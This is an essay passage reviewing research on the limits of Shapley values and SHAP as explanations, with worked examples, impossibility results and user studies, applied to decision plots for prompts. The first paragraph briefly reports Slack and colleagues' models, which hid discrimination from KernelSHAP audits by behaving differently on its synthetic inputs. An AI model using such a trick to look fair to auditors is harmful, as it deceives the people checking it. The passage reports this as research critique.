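Some researchers argue that even exact Shapley values are a poor measure of feature importance. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) first question the choice of value function. Filling in missing features independently of the rest creates unrealistic inputs, and the model's behaviour on those inputs affects the explanation. They cite an experiment by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real cases but looked fair in KernelSHAP's explanations because they behaved differently on the artificial inputs KernelSHAP generates.

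Filling in missing features according to the ones present avoids unrealistic inputs, but duplicating a feature in the dataset can then change the credit the other features get. Repetition in a masked prompt can have a similar effect. Suppose the score rises by one point only if both an income and a debt are left unmasked. If the prompt gives each once, each gets half a point. If it gives the debt twice and either mention is enough, the income gets 2/3 and each mention of the debt gets 1/6. Repeating the debt makes it look less important, since its two rows add up to only 1/3. The analyst can fix this by treating both mentions as one player, but only after noticing the repetition.

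If a model's output is the product of independent features that each average zero, SHAP gives every feature the same attribution, even when their values differ. These conditions are narrow, but SHAP splits any joint effect equally among the features that produce it, including the joint effect of the two words in "not bad".

A positive attribution also doesn't mean that increasing the feature's value would increase the output. Kumar and colleagues use the function 2 − (x − 1)², with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its average output is 0 and its output at x = 1 is 2, so x gets an attribution of +2. But 2 is the function's maximum, so any change in x would lower the output.

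One reply, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, is to treat Shapley values as explaining only why the model gave this output rather than the output for a chosen reference case. This interpretation suits a decision plot with a stated baseline. Kumar and colleagues object that a Shapley value still averages over many comparisons and doesn't correspond to any one action. They are correct, and this limits what a reader can conclude from a single step in the plot.

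*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about small changes to the input. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline, and linear means that the method treats each feature separately when the model is a sum of separate functions. In the worst case, attributions from these methods are no better than random guessing for telling whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly, or whether it changes at all.

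For example, suppose a model's only feature is income, and its score is 0 at the baseline and 1.4 at $85,000. Completeness requires the attribution for $85,000 to be +1.4, whether the score at $86,000 is higher or lower. With more features, sufficiently flexible models can also have the same attributions but behave differently near the input.

The proof requires a feature that takes a continuous range of values, or at least more than a few, and a baseline that includes values outside the range of the small change. The model must also be flexible enough to behave differently in different places, which is normally true of neural networks but not of linear models. So the theorem applies directly to numbers in a loan template and to token embeddings, but not to a sentence that is only present or absent. A zero attribution can also mislead for such a sentence, as the example of "bad" shows.

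Besides the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, for polynomial models and on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They advise defining the question and then querying the model directly. Someone who wants to know whether a lower debt would help applicant A can change the debt in the prompt and score it again, which takes one call.

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible explanation, roughly a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero, and an irrelevant one can have a nonzero value or even appear more important than a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misleading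 rankings occur for yes/no functions with any number of variables.

For example, suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor or a low debt, and all four combinations are equally common. An applicant has a guarantor and a high debt. The guarantor is enough for approval, so the debt is irrelevant in this sense. But the approval rate is 75% overall and only 50% among applicants with a high debt, so the debt still gets a Shapley value of −1/8, while the guarantor gets +3/8.

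*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed for explanation, and suggests that this is because they use coalitions that shouldn't count. That conclusion seems too strong. The −1/8 correctly reflects that a high debt makes approval less likely when nothing else is known, so the example shows that importance has two meanings rather than that the calculation is wrong. The logical definition is also hard to apply to open-ended text, where hardly anything short of the whole prompt guarantees an answer. But the objection does refute the common reading that a row near zero in the plot means the model would give the same answer without that feature.

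*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses features that carry overlapping information. Models that fit the data equally well may rely on different features, so no ranking of the features can be faithful to each model, stable across the models and complete all at once. This is a good reason to redraw a plot when a provider updates the model, though it doesn't make a plot of one fixed model wrong.

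### Whether the plot helps a reader

The evidence from user studies is discouraging, although little of it concerns language models. Kumar and colleagues describe an interview and survey study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of the SHAP package. The participants still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In a more controlled evaluation, Weerts and others found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

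Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others tested transparent models rather than SHAP displays. People who saw a clear model with few features predicted its outputs better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A readable decision plot could have the same effect. Kumar and colleagues also cite fieldwork in a company where managers accepted a model because its most important features matched their intuitions.

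Kumar and colleagues don't mention decision plots or language models in their accounts of these studies, so the results apply here only by analogy. People's ratings of the BERTScore and FeatureSHAP explanations do concern language models, but they measure whether an explanation seems convincing. A better experiment would show one group several prompts with the model's answers, and another group the same material with a decision plot. Both groups would then predict the model's answers to edited prompts, including some where an interaction makes the plot's largest step misleading.
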